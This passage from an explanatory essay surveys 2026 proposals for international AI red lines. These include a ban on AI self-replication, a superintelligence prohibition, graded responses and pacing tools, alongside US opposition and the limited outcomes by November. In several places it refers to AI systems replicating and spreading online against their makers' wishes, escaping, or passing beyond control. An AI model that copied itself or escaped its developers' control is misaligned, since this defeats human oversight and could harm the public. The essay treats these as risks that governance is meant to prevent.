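Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention whose parties agree at the start on a list of protocols, dates for negotiating them and how to verify compliance. AI self-replication could then have its own protocol, which governments could sign without first agreeing on how to treat superintelligence. However, setting dates doesn't oblige anyone to finish negotiating on time.

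### Now, later or never?

The Global Call's signatories asked for an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. By mid-2026 they included more than 300 prominent people, among them 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. All four IDAIS conveners signed. The best argument for their deadline is that AI develops faster than governments negotiate treaties. The campaign cites a 2024 expert forecast that AI systems could become able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. If that is roughly right, governments that wait for proof will begin negotiating after AI systems have gained this ability. A ban on uncontrolled copying would also sacrifice little, since hardly any customer wants AI systems that copy themselves this way.

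The campaign's precedents are less convincing. It cites the landmine treaty to show that determined countries can make binding rules without the great powers. That treaty still reduced mine use in the countries that joined, but a replication ban without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was meant for. The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale.

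The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories, including Bengio and Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a ban on the grounds that AI abilities are improving faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them, and that tests before release don't help with a system its makers can't control. If both premises are right, a list of red lines is inadequate, because a superintelligent system could presumably cross them all. But the prohibition would require developers to give up much more than a ban on copying would, and its drafters would have to define superintelligence before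 any exists.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, doubts that fixed red lines suit AI and would begin with shared terms and graded responses. There is a good case for this, because replication has stages, and a single line forces governments to treat a model that has passed three of them as either harmless or forbidden. Graded responses would let them react to each stage in proportion, as nuclear regulators do with their seven-level scale for incidents. Rivals could also agree on terms without trusting each other. The opinion article in The Korea Times likewise argues for transparency and narrow guardrails instead of a sweeping accord. The weakness of starting this way is that a government can learn the terms and attend the meetings without ever accepting a limit.

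In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter that called for preparing tools to pace AI development. This doesn't require anyone to decide now whether to slow down. If governments later want to, they will need tested monitors, trained inspectors and a procedure for stopping a training run, all of which take years to develop. The preparations would cost them only the research funding if they never slow down. However, a company could fund such preparations indefinitely instead of using them.

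The Trump administration opposes international rules on AI. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, before his Washington summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

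The case for this position depends on who would obey a treaty. American companies answer to courts, journalists and whistleblowers, so the United States would probably keep its promises or be caught breaking them. Chinese compliance would be much harder to check. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, has written that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith" on AI safety. If China broke the treaty, the leading country would give up its advantage for nothing. Domestic measures are also quicker. Six American companies signed a self-policing accord at the White House in September 2026, though it is only "morally binding", a phrase quoted in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

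America's lead is a weaker argument against an agreement than it looks. Tech Times also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected Chinese models to match the cyber abilities of Mythos within about six to twelve months. A lead of that length may be more useful for negotiating an agreement than as a reason to refuse one. And an escaped copy of an American model would harm Americans whether or not China had signed anything.

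| Position | Urgency | Can others check? | Trust in rivals | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines by the end of 2026 | Act before the dangerous ability arrives | Well enough to start, with an international body | A shared interest in avoiding disaster will do | Low, because the lines are narrow |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Act before anyone builds it | Through controls on development | Little, if everyone stops | High, but less than losing control |
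| Shared terms and graded responses | Start talking now and fix limits later | Not until both sides use the same terms | Grows with practice | Low at first |
| Preparation of pacing tools | Start the research now | Not yet, which is why the work is needed | Less necessary once the tools exist | Almost none until someone uses them |
| No international rules | Low, or a matter for each country | Not in China | Very little | High, because rivals would catch up |

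Further research could narrow some of these disagreements, because they are about evidence. If American and Chinese engineers both tried and failed to defeat a monitoring device, that would weaken the claim that nobody can check compliance. It is harder to settle how much each country would lose by restraining itself. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. In the payoff example, that holds only if winning the race alone is worth less than joint restraint, and Washington behaves as if it were worth more. The two sides are much closer on the narrow rule on replication, since neither government gains from a civilian model that copies itself against its maker's wishes.

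### What the deadline produced

By 24 November 2026, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had made no binding agreement on AI red lines. They had also not achieved either of the campaign's more modest aims for the year: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two political leaders had endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. They asked developers for mandatory testing before release and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross set capability thresholds. This is close to what the scientists in Venice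 had proposed two years earlier. But the text is not binding and names no thresholds, and, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had endorsed it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

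Talks on military AI made no more progress. In February, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a non-binding pledge on its responsible use, and the United States and China declined. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". On 21 November, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States.

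Two days later Guterres and Mottley closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Goldberg had explained beforehand, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the organisers did not plan to negotiate rules. The hosts called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

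Guterres wants the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to write it.
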